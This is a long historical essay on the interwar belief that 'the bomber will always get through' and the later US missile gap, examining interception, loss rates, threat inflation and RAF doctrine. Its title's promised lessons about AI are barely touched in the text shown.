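# "The bomber will always get through" and the missile gap: two inflated claims of unstoppable attack and what they teach about AI

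## What it means to call an attack unstoppable

The British politician Stanley Baldwin said in a 1932 speech that "the bomber will always get through", and the phrase became shorthand for the belief that no country could protect its cities from air attack. The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range nuclear missiles than America. Both beliefs influenced what governments built and how they treated their rivals, though both were badly wrong in some respects. People now claim, similarly, that no defence will hold against AI-run attacks, or that China is about to take a decisive lead in AI.

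### The two claims

Baldwin spoke in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932, at the end of a debate on disarmament. Airminded (2007), a history blog that transcribed the speech from *The Times*, notes that he was not prime minister at the time. He held a cabinet post with no major duties, but he led the Conservative Party, which had by far the most seats in the governing coalition. He told the House that "no power on earth" could protect the man in the street from bombing. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, he argued, so the defenders of a single large town would have to find a few passing aircraft in sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps full of cloud and fog. He said this was impossible, so the only defence was to kill more of the enemy's women and children, and faster.

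The claim of a missile gap came from more than one source. CIA (1975), a history of the agency's early work on Soviet missiles, traces the controversy to a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies, from late 1957. The Soviet Union had just tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which carries a warhead between continents in about half an hour, and had put the first two satellites into orbit. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958), then a senator from Massachusetts, warned that the years from 1960 to 1964 would be the most critical, because the Soviets would have "several times as many" missiles as the United States. He compared America's lost time with Britain's in the 1930s and cited Baldwin. Three years later the agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 ICBM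 launchers, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

### Five claims in one word

An attack that is unstoppable in the sense that frightened people in 1932 and 1958 has to meet five conditions:

1. The attackers will reach their targets.
2. Each one that arrives will do great damage.
3. The damage will decide the war.
4. No defence is coming that would change this.
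5. The enemy has enough weapons to do it.

Baldwin asserted the first four within a few minutes. He used the cubic miles to argue that bombers would arrive. He said that they could hit any town near an aerodrome within five minutes of the outbreak of war, on a scale inconceivable in the last war. He also said that the question was whose morale would shatter first, and that no expert in Europe would promise a remedy. He said much less about numbers. He raised German rearmament in the air as a danger, but told the House that Germany had no air force. A count of German aircraft therefore could not have refuted him in 1932, though a working method of interception, which means stopping attackers before they reach the target, could have.

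Kennedy was in the opposite position. Nobody had a weapon that could stop an ICBM in flight (he listed anti-missile missiles among American defences only "when available"), and nobody doubted what a hydrogen warhead would do to a city. The open question was how many missiles the Soviets would have. Kennedy conceded that America would keep enough weapons to inflict "virtual annihilation" on the Soviet Union, but he feared a surprise first strike meant to destroy those weapons before anyone could use them. The number mattered because it would take more than a handful of missiles to destroy a large bomber force on many bases, though several hundred might be enough.

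A rough formula shows how the conditions fit together. Let N be the number of weapons the attacker sends, a the share that arrive, and h the harm that each arrival does. The expected damage is then

D = N × a × h

and the attack decides the war if D is greater than T, the most that the victim can suffer and still fight on or hit back. To say that no defence is coming is to predict that a and h will stay high and T will stay low. Because the terms multiply, a very small value for any one of them can save the defender, and a very large value for one can make up for a small value elsewhere.

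Kennedy offered the Senate a formula he called the "deterrent ratio", which he admitted was oversimplified. On one side he added up Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and the vulnerability of American forces. On the other he added up American retaliatory power, American defences and the vulnerability of the Soviet Union. Adding these terms is a flaw, because exposed American air bases then tilt the balance towards Moscow by the same amount whether it has ten missiles or a thousand. Multiplying vulnerability by striking power would make exposed bases matter much less when there are only ten missiles to hit them, which is roughly the situation the 1961 estimate described.

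### Defences other than interception

"Unstoppable" can mean that defenders cannot prevent an attack, cannot blunt it or cannot survive it, and a country may fail at one of these but manage another. Baldwin's cubic miles concern only interception, which lowers *a*. In the first months after Hiroshima, Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, took a broader view of defence. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) describes all defence against missiles, from shells to rockets, as a combination of reducing the number that the enemy can throw or aim well and absorbing those that strike. A large warship uses guns and escorts to reduce that number, and armour and watertight compartments to absorb the hits.

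A country can limit the damage from an attack in several ways. It can hide its targets or keep them moving. *Assumption Testing* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition quickly destroyed Iraq's fixed air defences but did not achieve one confirmed kill against its truck-mounted Scud missiles. A country can also harden its targets with concrete and earth. The Hoover Institution objects to Brodie's book on these grounds, arguing that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, and that a 20-kiloton bomb may do little to a hardened target. The objection is fair for missile silos and command posts but weaker for cities, which nobody can bury. A country can also disperse its people, factories or aircraft so that each arrival destroys less. Repair after an attack raises T, because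 a city that restores its water and railways within days can take many more raids than one that cannot.

The threat of retaliation is a different kind of defence, meant to deter the enemy from attacking rather than to stop bombers or shelter people. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, argued that a good chance of retaliation, or even the enemy's belief in one, would be enough. Some weapons must survive the first blow, so hiding, hardening and dispersal are still needed to protect the weapons. Strategists call a force that can survive and retaliate a second-strike force. Brodie wanted the threat to prevent war, unlike Baldwin, whose similar-sounding remark that "the only defence is in offence" described a race to kill once war had begun.

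### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much effort a successful attack takes compared with the effort needed to defeat it. Political scientists first developed the idea for armies. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on forces to hold it. If a defender can offset each dollar the attacker spends by spending fifty cents, defence has the advantage. The ratio can change as both sides spend more, a possibility that *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* explores for invasions and cyberattacks.

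The concept causes trouble when people use it loosely, partly because of its baseline. Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual, because he thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending. A writer can therefore call a period offence-dominant without implying that defence was hopeless.

The other is the test of success. The Stimson Center paper argues that defence has mostly had the advantage in air warfare since radar came into use in the early 1940s. It counts an air attack as successful only if it wins control of the air, and says outright that penetrating enemy airspace is not enough. Baldwin was talking about penetration, so his claim is compatible with the paper's. Defenders can have the advantage in the fight for control of the air while bombers still reach the city, and whether that counts as a defence depends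 on what the bombers carry.

### What a loss rate does

The loss rate is the share of attacking aircraft or missiles that the defenders destroy on each raid. If the loss rate is p, the share of a bomber force left after n raids, with no replacements, is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A standard tour for a crew in RAF Bomber Command, the British force that bombed Germany in the Second World War, was thirty raids. If 5% of the force was lost on each raid, about 21% would remain after thirty (0.95 multiplied by itself thirty times). Airmen often did this sum wrongly. According to the Bomber Command Museum's *Bomber Command Aircrew*, a man facing a 3% risk per raid could multiply by thirty and conclude that he had a 90% chance of being lost, when his actual chance was 60%. Canadian Halifax bombers had higher losses, averaging 6.05% per raid between March 1943 and February 1944, and the museum puts survival over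 a tour at that rate at 16%.

The same arithmetic shows how heavy an entire campaign would be. Suppose a force of 100 bombers flies thirty raids without replacing its losses, and the defenders shoot down their share on each raid before the bombs fall.

| Loss rate per raid | Bombers left after 30 raids | Bomb loads delivered in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 3% | 40 | about 1,940 |
| 5% | 21 | about 1,490 |
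| 10% | 4 | about 860 |
| 90% | 0 | about 11 |

Real air forces replace aircraft, and their loss rates rise and fall, so the table is only a guide. But it shows how a defence can look feeble on any one night and still work. At a loss rate of 10%, nine bombers in ten get through each time, so "the bomber will always get through" may be true of every raid, yet the force is almost gone by the end of the month's flying and the bombers lose the campaign. Brodie and colleagues took about 10% as the limit for a worthwhile bombing campaign, but warned that the true limit depended on replacements, morale and the value of the damage.

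That reasoning depends on the attacker having to return many times. In the last row, the defenders shoot down 90 of the 100 bombers on the first night. If the ten survivors carry conventional bombs, they damage a city, and the enemy has almost no bombers left for further raids. If they carry hydrogen bombs, the country may lose ten cities. Brodie and colleagues estimated that the single plane that bombed Hiroshima did damage that would otherwise have taken at least 500 bomber sorties. Ten bombs of that size would match at least 5,000 sorties, more than the hundred bombers could fly in thirty raids even if none were shot down, and hydrogen bombs are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

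In 1944 Germany attacked London with the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb. By the official count in Time's *World Battlefronts: Battle of England: The Score for Robots*, the Germans launched 8,000 of them in eighty days, and the 2,300 that reached their targets killed 5,817 people, or between two and three for each arrival. Over eighteen months, the Allies dropped 100,000 tons of bombs on the launching coast and lost 450 planes and 2,900 airmen to suppress the V-1, which carried about a ton of explosives. On the best day, 28 August, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England. Brodie and colleagues observed that Londoners would not have thought much of that record if the other four had been atomic bombs.

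If even one weapon getting through would do intolerable harm, a defence has to be close to perfect. Suppose it has a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 attackers, and each attempt is independent of the rest. The chance that none gets through is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same guns and fighters may therefore succeed or fail depending only on how much harm one arrival does, and a claim about interception means little until the speaker specifies that harm.

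### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* stresses that it "need not involve lying". A common method is to describe a frightening possibility without saying how likely it is.

Some caution is reasonable in anyone whose job is to warn, but it is harder to say where caution ends and threat inflation begins. Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) gives four signs of inflation, any one of which is enough: the claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible; the speaker assumes the worst case on a series of largely unrelated questions; the speaker accepts alarming evidence more readily than reassuring evidence; or the argument is circular, as when someone infers weapons from hostile intentions and then cites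 the weapons as proof of those intentions. The second sign applies directly to claims of unstoppable attack. Someone who thinks each of the five conditions is 80% likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three.

Exaggeration can begin as honest error. Lin (2012) notes that many analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how bad the harm could be, but the worst case is rarely the most likely one. Psychology may also contribute. *The Damocles Delusion* found in survey experiments in China and the United States that people who were made to feel that their country is powerful saw more threat, apparently because the feeling encouraged intuitive thinking. If officials react the same way, strong countries will tend to overrate dangers without anyone intending it.

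An agency that exists to meet a danger has an institutional interest in describing that danger as large, and its staff may well believe what they say. Outsiders can seldom check its claims because, as the Cato Institute chapter notes, few organizations can afford the surveillance needed to locate foreign missiles. Rival agencies sometimes correct each other, since an air force may lose funding if the army's exaggerations go unchallenged.

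The third source is deliberate deception, and Kaufmann's evidence for it is the American campaign for war with Iraq in 2002 and 2003. He argues that senior officials had already chosen their policy, then picked intelligence that was politically useful and suppressed what contradicted it. The Cato Institute chapter goes further and treats deliberate deception by leaders as the main reason nations misjudge threats.

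The missile gap is hard to reconcile with so general a view. According to the CIA history, the dispute centered on an "information gap" that closed only in late 1961. In a September 1961 memorandum in the State Department records, the agencies' estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 ranged from "a few" to 125. A senator who said 100 that spring would have been far too high but still within the range that professionals took seriously, so he would have passed Kaufmann's test of plausibility. But that test assumes disinterested experts, and some of the estimators worked for the armed services whose budgets depended on the answer.

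## How the claim about bombers was built, 1917 to 1932

Britain's fear of the bomber began with a small amount of real bombing. Between 1914 and 1918, German airships and aeroplanes dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the country, killing 1,413 people and injuring 3,407, or about 16 casualties per ton. These figures come from *The Expected Attack*, a chapter by Richard Titmuss in the British official history of the Second World War. London's rate was much higher, at 52 casualties per ton in sixteen night raids by aeroplanes in 1917 and 1918, and 121 per ton in two daylight raids.

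The daylight raid of 13 June 1917 was the deadliest of the war. According to Jones's *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), twenty Gotha bombers killed 162 people and injured 432. One bomb killed 18 young children at a school in Poplar. Another daylight raid on 7 July killed 57. Newspapers complained that Londoners had had no warning and no effective defence, which may be why the daylight raids did so much harm.

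### The 50-per-ton rule

In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's planning officers, estimated the casualties of a future war. They rounded the night-raid ratio to 50 casualties per ton of bombs for crowded places such as London, and assumed that one casualty in three would die.

Titmuss found faults in this calculation in his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The Air Staff had divided 1,088 casualties by 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5. Shells from anti-aircraft guns had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter in the East End had caused another 28. A further 123 came from a single disaster at a printing works in Long Acre, where people were sheltering in the basement.

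| Raids counted | Casualties | Tons | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| London night raids, Air Staff's figures | 1,088 | 21 | 52 |
| London night raids, official history's tonnage | 1,088 | 24.5 | 44 |
| London night raids, official history's tonnage, leaving out the shells and the shelter rush | 930 | 24.5 | 38 |
| All raids on Britain | 4,820 | 300 | 16 |

None of this proves that the Air Staff went looking for a frightening number. They expected three-quarters of the bombs to fall by day, and if they had weighted the daylight and night ratios accordingly they would have arrived at about 104 per ton. (The daylight ratio itself probably owed something to a slip. The Air Staff used a figure of 532 injured where the true number was 432, which is the toll Jones gives for 13 June.)

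The more serious error was to extrapolate so far from so small a sample. The worst German raid had dropped about three tons of bombs on London. In 1922 Lord Balfour, chairing the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main forum for defence planning, warned that a continental enemy could drop 75 tons a day on the city indefinitely. A 1924 estimate put the first day's attack at 100 tons. At 50 casualties per ton, that means 5,000 casualties in a day, slightly more than Britain had suffered from bombing in the entire war. Titmuss objects that the ratio could not have held for long under such an attack, because death, injury and flight would have left fewer people for each further ton to hit.

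By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure for casualties per ton of bombs came from, though they kept using it to estimate casualties. Late in 1938 the Home Office raised it to 72, based on reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole of the Spanish war. These gave 17 casualties per ton, close to the British national average for 1914 to 1918, but Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the planners who needed the new figures ever saw them.

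### A service with a stake in bombing

The raids of 1917 also led Britain to create a new armed service. On 11 July the War Cabinet asked the prime minister, David Lloyd George, and the South African general Jan Smuts to examine air defence and the organisation of the air services. Eight days later, as Alexander recounts in *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, they recommended a single commander for London's guns and fighters. Major General E. B. Ashmore took the post. He put a belt of guns 25 miles east of the city, with a zone for fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines from his ground observers. The defenders turned back two raids in August, and the Germans switched to night raids. On 19 May 1918 guns and fighters shot down six Gothas, and the night raids stopped.

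The committee's other report was mostly about attack. Smuts (1917), in *Air Organization and the Direction of Aerial Operations*, predicted that air operations might become the principal operations of war, with armies and navies subordinate, and recommended merging the army's and navy's flying services. The RAF was formed the following April. The panic of summer 1917 thus led to both the RAF and an air defence that worked tolerably well, though the RAF's leaders would soon doubt that such a defence could work.

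The RAF nearly came to an end after the First World War. It shrank from 22,000 aircraft to 200 in five months, and on 20 January 1920 it disbanded its only home-defence squadron, a low point that Jordan describes in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*. Gardner's *Whitehall Warriors* (2020) describes successive attacks on the RAF's independence. By January 1921 senior politicians and officials were suggesting that a third service was an extravagance, and Andrew Bonar Law, who became prime minister in 1922, was inclined to abolish it.

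After Britain and France quarrelled over German reparations, a committee under Lord Salisbury pointed to 600 French bombers that could supposedly drop as much on London in a day as the Germans had in the whole of the First World War. Few people seriously expected France to attack, but in June 1923 the Cabinet approved a home defence force of 52 squadrons. Alexander judges that this decision secured the RAF's independence.

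The airmen therefore had good reason to think highly of bombers. The navy and army had both run home air defence during the war and could have asked for it back, but neither had much claim to bombing enemy cities. BMMHS's *The British Air Power Delusion 1906-1941* calls the RAF "the gatekeeper of its own legacy" and criticises the boastful stories that Hugh Trenchard, who commanded the force bombing Germany in 1918, fed to the newspapers. Almost nobody outside the RAF could check its forecasts. In 1922 the Air Staff told a sub-committee that Britain faced near-certain destruction without strong air defences. The members accepted the argument but would neither endorse nor dispute the prediction, because they had no experience to test it against.

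### Trenchard and Douhet

Trenchard led the RAF through the 1920s. As early as 1916 he had argued that the aeroplane was not a weapon of defence, partly because there was too much sky to guard. He made his best-known claim about attack in a December 1918 despatch on his bombing force, where he wrote that the "moral effect" of bombing, meaning its effect on morale, outweighed the material effect "in a proportion of 20 to 1". Thin (2008) reprints the despatch in *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*.

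He gave no measurement for this, and it is hard to see how he could have, since morale has no unit that can be compared with physical damage. But the ratio helped justify his strategy. Trenchard had too few aircraft to destroy any one industrial town, so he had chosen to bomb as many towns as he could reach, on the ground that no town would then feel safe. If most of the effect came from fear, a scattered campaign that did little physical damage could still count as a success. Of the 550 tons his force dropped, about 220 fell on airfields.

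In papers of 1921 and 1922, the Air Ministry explained how bombing could force a country to surrender. German raids had come at intervals, so people could leave their shelters knowing they probably had a few quiet days ahead. The ministry expected a future enemy to attack without pause. Nobody could sound an all-clear, trains would stop running on time, food would arrive irregularly, and after three weeks or a month a frightened population would force its government to sue for peace. As evidence, the ministry offered letters from Hull, where tens of thousands of people had walked out into the fields during alarms that followed a Zeppelin raid in 1915. It also cited the German town of Bous, which had 293 alarms in 1918 but only seven raids. The Bous figures are good evidence that bombers can disrupt a town without bombing it, but not that such disruption leads to surrender.

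By 1928 Trenchard had a fuller theory, which he set out for the heads of the army and navy. He argued that an army must normally beat the enemy's army before it can reach anything else, but an air force can fly over the armies and strike factories, docks, railways and communications without first defeating the opposing air force. The side that bombs harder will frighten its enemy into calling aircraft home for protection, and so gain air superiority as a by-product. Trenchard had already told his staff in 1923 that air war was like football, in which a team that only defends its goal cannot win, and that in a bombing duel the French would "squeal before we did".

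He did not, however, believe that air power alone could finish a great war, and he called it illegitimate to bomb a city only to terrorise civilians. He thought it legitimate to terrorise munitions workers into staying away from the factory, because the factory was a military target. Thin thinks the distinction was largely for show. In a private exchange in 1923, the senior officer T. C. R. Higgins wanted the RAF to admit openly that each side would attack the other's civilians. The deputy chief of the Air Staff, John Steel, insisted on aiming at military targets near populated areas, "which will produce the moral effect we require". The other service chiefs were not persuaded in 1928. Sir George Milne, for the army, observed that almost every town makes something an army can use. Sir Charles Madden, for the navy, said that nobody had shown that bombing towns lowered morale, and that Germany's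 unrestricted submarine campaign had tended to stiffen British resolve.

In Italy, General Giulio Douhet had reached a starker position in *The Command of the Air* (1921). Carter (1998), in *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive*, sums up part of it as the claim that no defence against aircraft was possible. Douhet reasoned that aircraft could strike anywhere, so a defender would have to be strong everywhere while the attacker massed its whole force against one place. He wanted a country to put its money into bombers, destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground, and then attack the enemy's cities until their people demanded peace. Trenchard saw no need to destroy the enemy's aircraft first, but both men counted on civilians giving way.

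The evidence for that was thin. A British committee on air raid precautions reported in 1924 that the moral effect of bombing would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect, and suggested that the workers who ran vital public services might collapse. It had reports from industry and the railways, and it knew that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in the Underground one night in February 1918 from perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft. But the people sheltering may have been taking a sensible precaution rather than panicking. Titmuss went through thousands of the planners' papers and found almost no sign that their fear for morale rested on much besides instinct. Jones finds that Londoners were outraged and frightened at first but then adapted, and that no sustained public campaign to end the war emerged.

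By then the idea had spread well beyond the RAF. Writers called it the knock-out blow, a sudden mass bombing that would defeat a country within days or weeks. In *The Next War in the Air*, Holman (2009) finds that it became a consensus during the 1920s and was nearly an orthodoxy in the 1930s, among pacifists and militarists alike.

### What the defenders could do

The technical argument against the fighter was better than the argument about morale. It rested mostly on how little time fighters had to climb. Keeping patrols in the air all day took too many aircraft, so fighters waited on the ground and had to reach the bombers' height before the bombers passed. The planners of the 52-squadron force therefore began their fighter zone 35 miles inland and made it 15 miles deep.

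In 1918, reports reached London's defences in a minute, and fighters took another five to get off the ground. With the same delays, a Bristol Bulldog, a fighter of 1929 that took 14½ minutes to climb to 20,000 feet, would reach that height after 20½ minutes. In that time a bomber flying at 120 miles an hour would cover 41 miles, and the Bulldog could meet it inside the zone. A bomber flying at 180 miles an hour would cover about 61 miles and would already have left the zone. The Hawker Fury, which reached the same height in about 7½ minutes, could catch even the faster bomber after some 40 miles. But the Fury was a daylight-only interceptor, and the plan provided for just three squadrons of interceptors. Most of the force flew slower fighters that carried heavy radios and could land safely at night, and the RAF accepted that its own single-engine day bombers would outrun them. Fairey Fox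 bombers did outpace the defending fighters, and in the 1930s the Hawker Hart bomber was as fast as or faster than most of the fighter force.

More warning would have solved much of this. The best available method was the sound mirror, a large structure that gathered the noise of distant engines. One form was 200 feet long. In the exercises of 1934, the mirrors located every raid on the areas they covered, but at widely varying distances. A bomber at 180 miles an hour flies three miles a minute, so a mirror that picked it up 15 miles away gave the defenders five minutes' warning.

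From 1927 the RAF tested its defences in mock air wars over southern England. Alexander reports that fighters intercepted half the raids in 1927 and all but nine of 57 daylight raids in 1928. In 1931, he says, they met 83% of the daylight raids on London and 46% of the night raids. Thin says that fighters intercepted half the raids in 1928 and that there was no exercise in 1931, so one of them must have a date or a count wrong. In both accounts, the defenders found a large share of the raids.

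Defenders could find a raid without being able to stop it. In the 1928 exercise, according to Thin, the umpires ruled that the defenders had shot down 25% of the bombers. At that rate, three in four bombers would survive one raid, but only about six in a hundred would survive ten. The Germans had suspended their campaign against England in 1918 when losses passed 14%. The exercise therefore suggested that the defence could not prevent a bad first night in London but might well have forced an enemy to abandon a long campaign.

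Nobody fired a shot, so the umpires calculated losses from the number of aircraft present. Thin argues that their formula credited bombers with far too much killing power. Alexander suspects that the umpires were rewarding concentration, and that critics have misread a standard rule under which a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. Bomber crews "hit" a target by flying over it and photographing it, which tested neither their aim nor their bombs.

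Thin says the planners ignored the heavy losses and kept believing in the bomber. That would fit what Carter calls a cult of the offensive, in which an armed service believes in attack so firmly that it stops examining its own doctrine. The RAF's spending fits this description less well. Trenchard first proposed 39 bomber squadrons and 13 fighter squadrons for the home force. His senior officers argued with him, and the resulting plan had 35 bomber squadrons and 17 fighter squadrons. The fighter squadrons formed sooner because they were easier to man and equip.

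The historian John Ferris goes much further. Jordan quotes his verdict that by 1934 "British air defence was the best on earth", and Jordan and Alexander largely side with him. They point to a single command, a network of observers with direct telephone lines, and fighters that improved quickly. But *Preparing for War*, a study of RAF reforms in the 1930s, holds that in 1933 the bomber generally did get through, because there was no reliable way to intercept it. The two views are less opposed than they look, because "best on earth" compares Britain with other countries, most of which had very little air defence. Ferris's case is strong on organisation, which Britain had and could build on, but weaker on warning time, which faster bombers were steadily reducing.

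### Baldwin's cubic miles

When Baldwin spoke in November 1932, he had sat on the Committee of Imperial Defence for most of ten years and chaired it for five. His case against interception sounded like a calculation, but he stumbled over it. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he withdrew the word "simple" from "simple mathematical calculation", then gave the size of a defended sector as up to hundreds of millions of cubic miles. He apologised, said he was no mathematician, and corrected the figure to tens or hundreds of cubic miles.

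He gave the example of a single sector of 100 cubic miles, filled with cloud and fog. He argued that it would take an impossibly large number of fighters to have much chance of catching "odd aeroplanes" in it.

A box of air 20,000 feet high with a volume of a hundred cubic miles covers only 26 square miles of ground, about five miles by five, so the figure is less immense than it sounds. Greater London covered roughly 750 square miles and had some 2,800 cubic miles of air above it up to the same height. If volume were what mattered, Baldwin could have used that larger figure to make the danger sound far worse.

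Volume matters when the defenders are searching at random. A pilot who can see for a distance r in every direction, and flies at speed v for a time t, searches a tube of air with a volume of roughly

π × r² × v × t

A bomber flying at 120 miles an hour crosses the five-mile box in two and a half minutes. In that time a fighter at 180 miles an hour flies 7½ miles. If its pilot can see for a mile, he searches nearly 24 cubic miles, and four or five fighters could cover the whole box. If cloud cuts his view to 100 yards, he searches less than a tenth of a cubic mile, and covering the box would take more than 1,300 fighters. So Baldwin was right, on his own terms, that fighters in thick cloud with nobody to guide them would almost never find a bomber.

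But he assumed, without saying so, that the defenders had to search blind. A pilot who is told the bomber's position, height and heading only has to search a small part of the sky. In clear air, a report accurate to within a mile or so would often be enough, whether the surrounding sky measured 100 cubic miles or 10,000. Ashmore had begun to supply such reports in 1918, using observers, telephones and a central operations room. By the 1931 exercises, according to Alexander, controllers on the ground were directing fighters towards the raids. Some experts in Europe did think interception possible. Higgins, who had commanded Britain's home-defence squadrons in the war, argued in the 1920s that fighters with radio and timely reports could find and destroy bombers, and other senior airmen agreed.

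Baldwin also counted bad weather as a problem for the defenders but not for the attackers, who had to see the town they meant to bomb. In the 1927 exercise the bombers did best in cloud that had gaps to bomb through. Trenchard's despatch described weeks in the autumn of 1918 when wind, rain and mist kept his squadrons from distant targets, and German crews had needed moonlight and fine weather to find London. Bad weather did still hamper the defence, because observers on the ground could not track aircraft they could not see, and nobody in 1932 had an instrument that could follow an aircraft reliably through cloud, as radar later would.

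Alexander calls Baldwin "disingenuous", given the exercise results, and suggests that "some bombers would always get through" would have been more accurate. That seems a little harsh, because Baldwin was warning the man in the street that no power could guarantee his safety. An 83% interception rate does not contradict that warning, since the remaining 17% of bombers might still kill him. But Baldwin's argument about cubic miles supports a much stronger claim, that defenders could hardly catch any bombers at all. He moved from one claim to the other without distinguishing them, and his famous sentence is vague enough to mean either.

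He also said that air warfare was "still in its infancy" and expected scientists to get around any limit on the size of aircraft by inventing a walnut-sized bomb as powerful as a large one, but he imagined no comparable invention for the defence. After saying that the only defence was in offence, he told the House that Britain had been quietly taking precautions and that any government which neglected them would have been guilty of "criminal negligence". Precautions are a form of defence, and he evidently thought they were worth having.

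Few of Baldwin's listeners seem to have wanted to argue. Airminded notes that *The Times* reported deep and almost emotional applause. Baldwin wanted to win support for air disarmament, and *The Spectator* (1932) was less enthusiastic on that point. It called the speech "a psychological triumph" but complained that both ends of its practical argument were unresolved, and asked whether Baldwin intended to propose abolishing flying.

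## What the fear of bombers was used to argue for, 1932 to 1938

Baldwin had already partly answered *The Spectator*'s question about flying. In the same speech, as abridged in the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008), he said that only abolishing flight would disarm the air completely, and that mankind had never gone back on an invention. He wanted governments to abolish their air forces if they could, but because airliners could carry bombs, he also asked them to work out whether they could control civil aviation.

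In July 1934 the government asked Parliament for a larger RAF, and Lord Ponsonby, who led Labour in the Lords, quoted the same sentence of Baldwin's against the request. He argued that if no power on earth could protect the man in the street, a huge air force was no defence either. Baldwin replied a week later that *some* bombers would always get through, but that a strong force might make an attacker wonder whether the raid was worth the trouble. Clement Attlee, Labour's deputy leader, promised to go on quoting the original version. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II*, which follows the phrase through British newspapers, finds that nobody in the debate disputed it.

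Baldwin's revised argument, which is about loss rates, is much easier to defend than his earlier one about cubic miles of airspace. It would have made a good case for fighters, but the plan he was defending would give Britain 43 squadrons of bombers at home and only 28 of fighters.

### Taking bombers away from everyone

Supporters of international control began from Baldwin's premise. If no country can keep bombers out, they argued, a national air force can only take revenge, and everyone would be safer if nobody had bombers. But once governments scrapped their bombers, airliners would be the most dangerous aircraft left, and the country with the largest airline could threaten the rest, so an international body would have to run the airlines too. That body would also need its own air force, ready at all times, because a government might still cheat, and its bombers could strike long before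 the members of the League of Nations agreed to send help.

France put most of this argument to the Disarmament Conference at Geneva in February 1932. The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) sorts military aircraft by unladen weight. Any country could keep its lightest aircraft. It could keep those of medium weight only if it promised to lend them to the League for use against an aggressor, and it would hand the heaviest over to an international air force. Only an air transport service under the League could build or fly large airliners, and the League could requisition them at any time. A country that was unlawfully bombed could retaliate immediately with all its forces.

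The French left the weight limits as letters (x, y and z) for experts to fill in. They attached conditions, including compulsory arbitration and an agreed definition of an aggressor. Nothing would take effect until every party had ratified the treaty. German delegates called the plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral", according to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*. The Spectator liked putting the deadliest weapons under the League but pointed out that this implied an armed super-state, which the League's members had never agreed to create.

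It is not clear that France meant it. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) quotes Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan, admitting privately that its central idea of common action against aggressors was "unreal" and was useful only as a tactic for winning over public opinion. Davies still argues that France went on to concede more than any other great power. Britain conceded little, and the historian Dick Richardson, whom Davies cites, holds that most countries at Geneva would have abolished both bombing aircraft and bombing from the air, but that Britain kept asking for an exemption for "police bombing", which the RAF used to keep order in places such as Iraq. Britain's draft treaty of March 1933 would have banned bombing with that exception.

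This was an awkward position for a government whose most powerful member had called for the abolition of air forces, but it may not be why the talks failed. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, attributes the failure to a problem of definition, since nobody could devise a rule that would stop an aggressor from dropping bombs from aircraft that the treaty did not class as bombers. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the delegates gave up the following June.

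### An air police

The campaign for an international air force grew in Britain even as the conference failed (Holman 2009, *World police for world peace*). The philanthropist Lord Davies founded a society, the New Commonwealth, to promote the idea. The League of Nations Union, a non-party body, adopted a version of the proposal in 1934, and Labour included one in its 1935 manifesto. Winston Churchill became president of the New Commonwealth's British section in 1936, while also demanding more aircraft for the RAF.

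Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, published perhaps the most influential scheme in 1934. He proposed a League corps of 1,000 aircraft at a cost of up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. Its bases would be in smaller countries such as Sweden, where no great power could seize them. Although he thought air defence hopeless, he wanted the corps to fly only fighters. He reasoned that once governments had disbanded their air forces, the fighters would face converted airliners at worst, and could also attack the airliners' undefended aerodromes.

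This was a clever answer to Baldwin, because it would give fighters the advantage over bombers by treaty. But the airliners of 1934 were too fast for his plan. Churchill told the House that November that Germany had 200 to 300 mail and passenger planes capable of 220 to 230 miles an hour, which mechanics could turn into bombers within hours (Hansard, 1934). The RAF's fastest fighter had a top speed of 223 miles an hour. Churchill may have exaggerated the numbers, but *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of the RAF, also says that the best German and American airliners were faster than the RAF's aircraft. The League's corps would have needed better fighters than any Britain then had in service.

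The force would also have needed every strong country to join. By 1937 Germany and Italy clearly would not, and L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore and one of the campaign's most vocal supporters, raised the requirement to some 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force. His force would bomb as well as defend. In a fictional epilogue to one of his books, it wrecks Italy's ports and dams and the Italians panic and give in, which is the kind of knock-out blow he had started out warning against.

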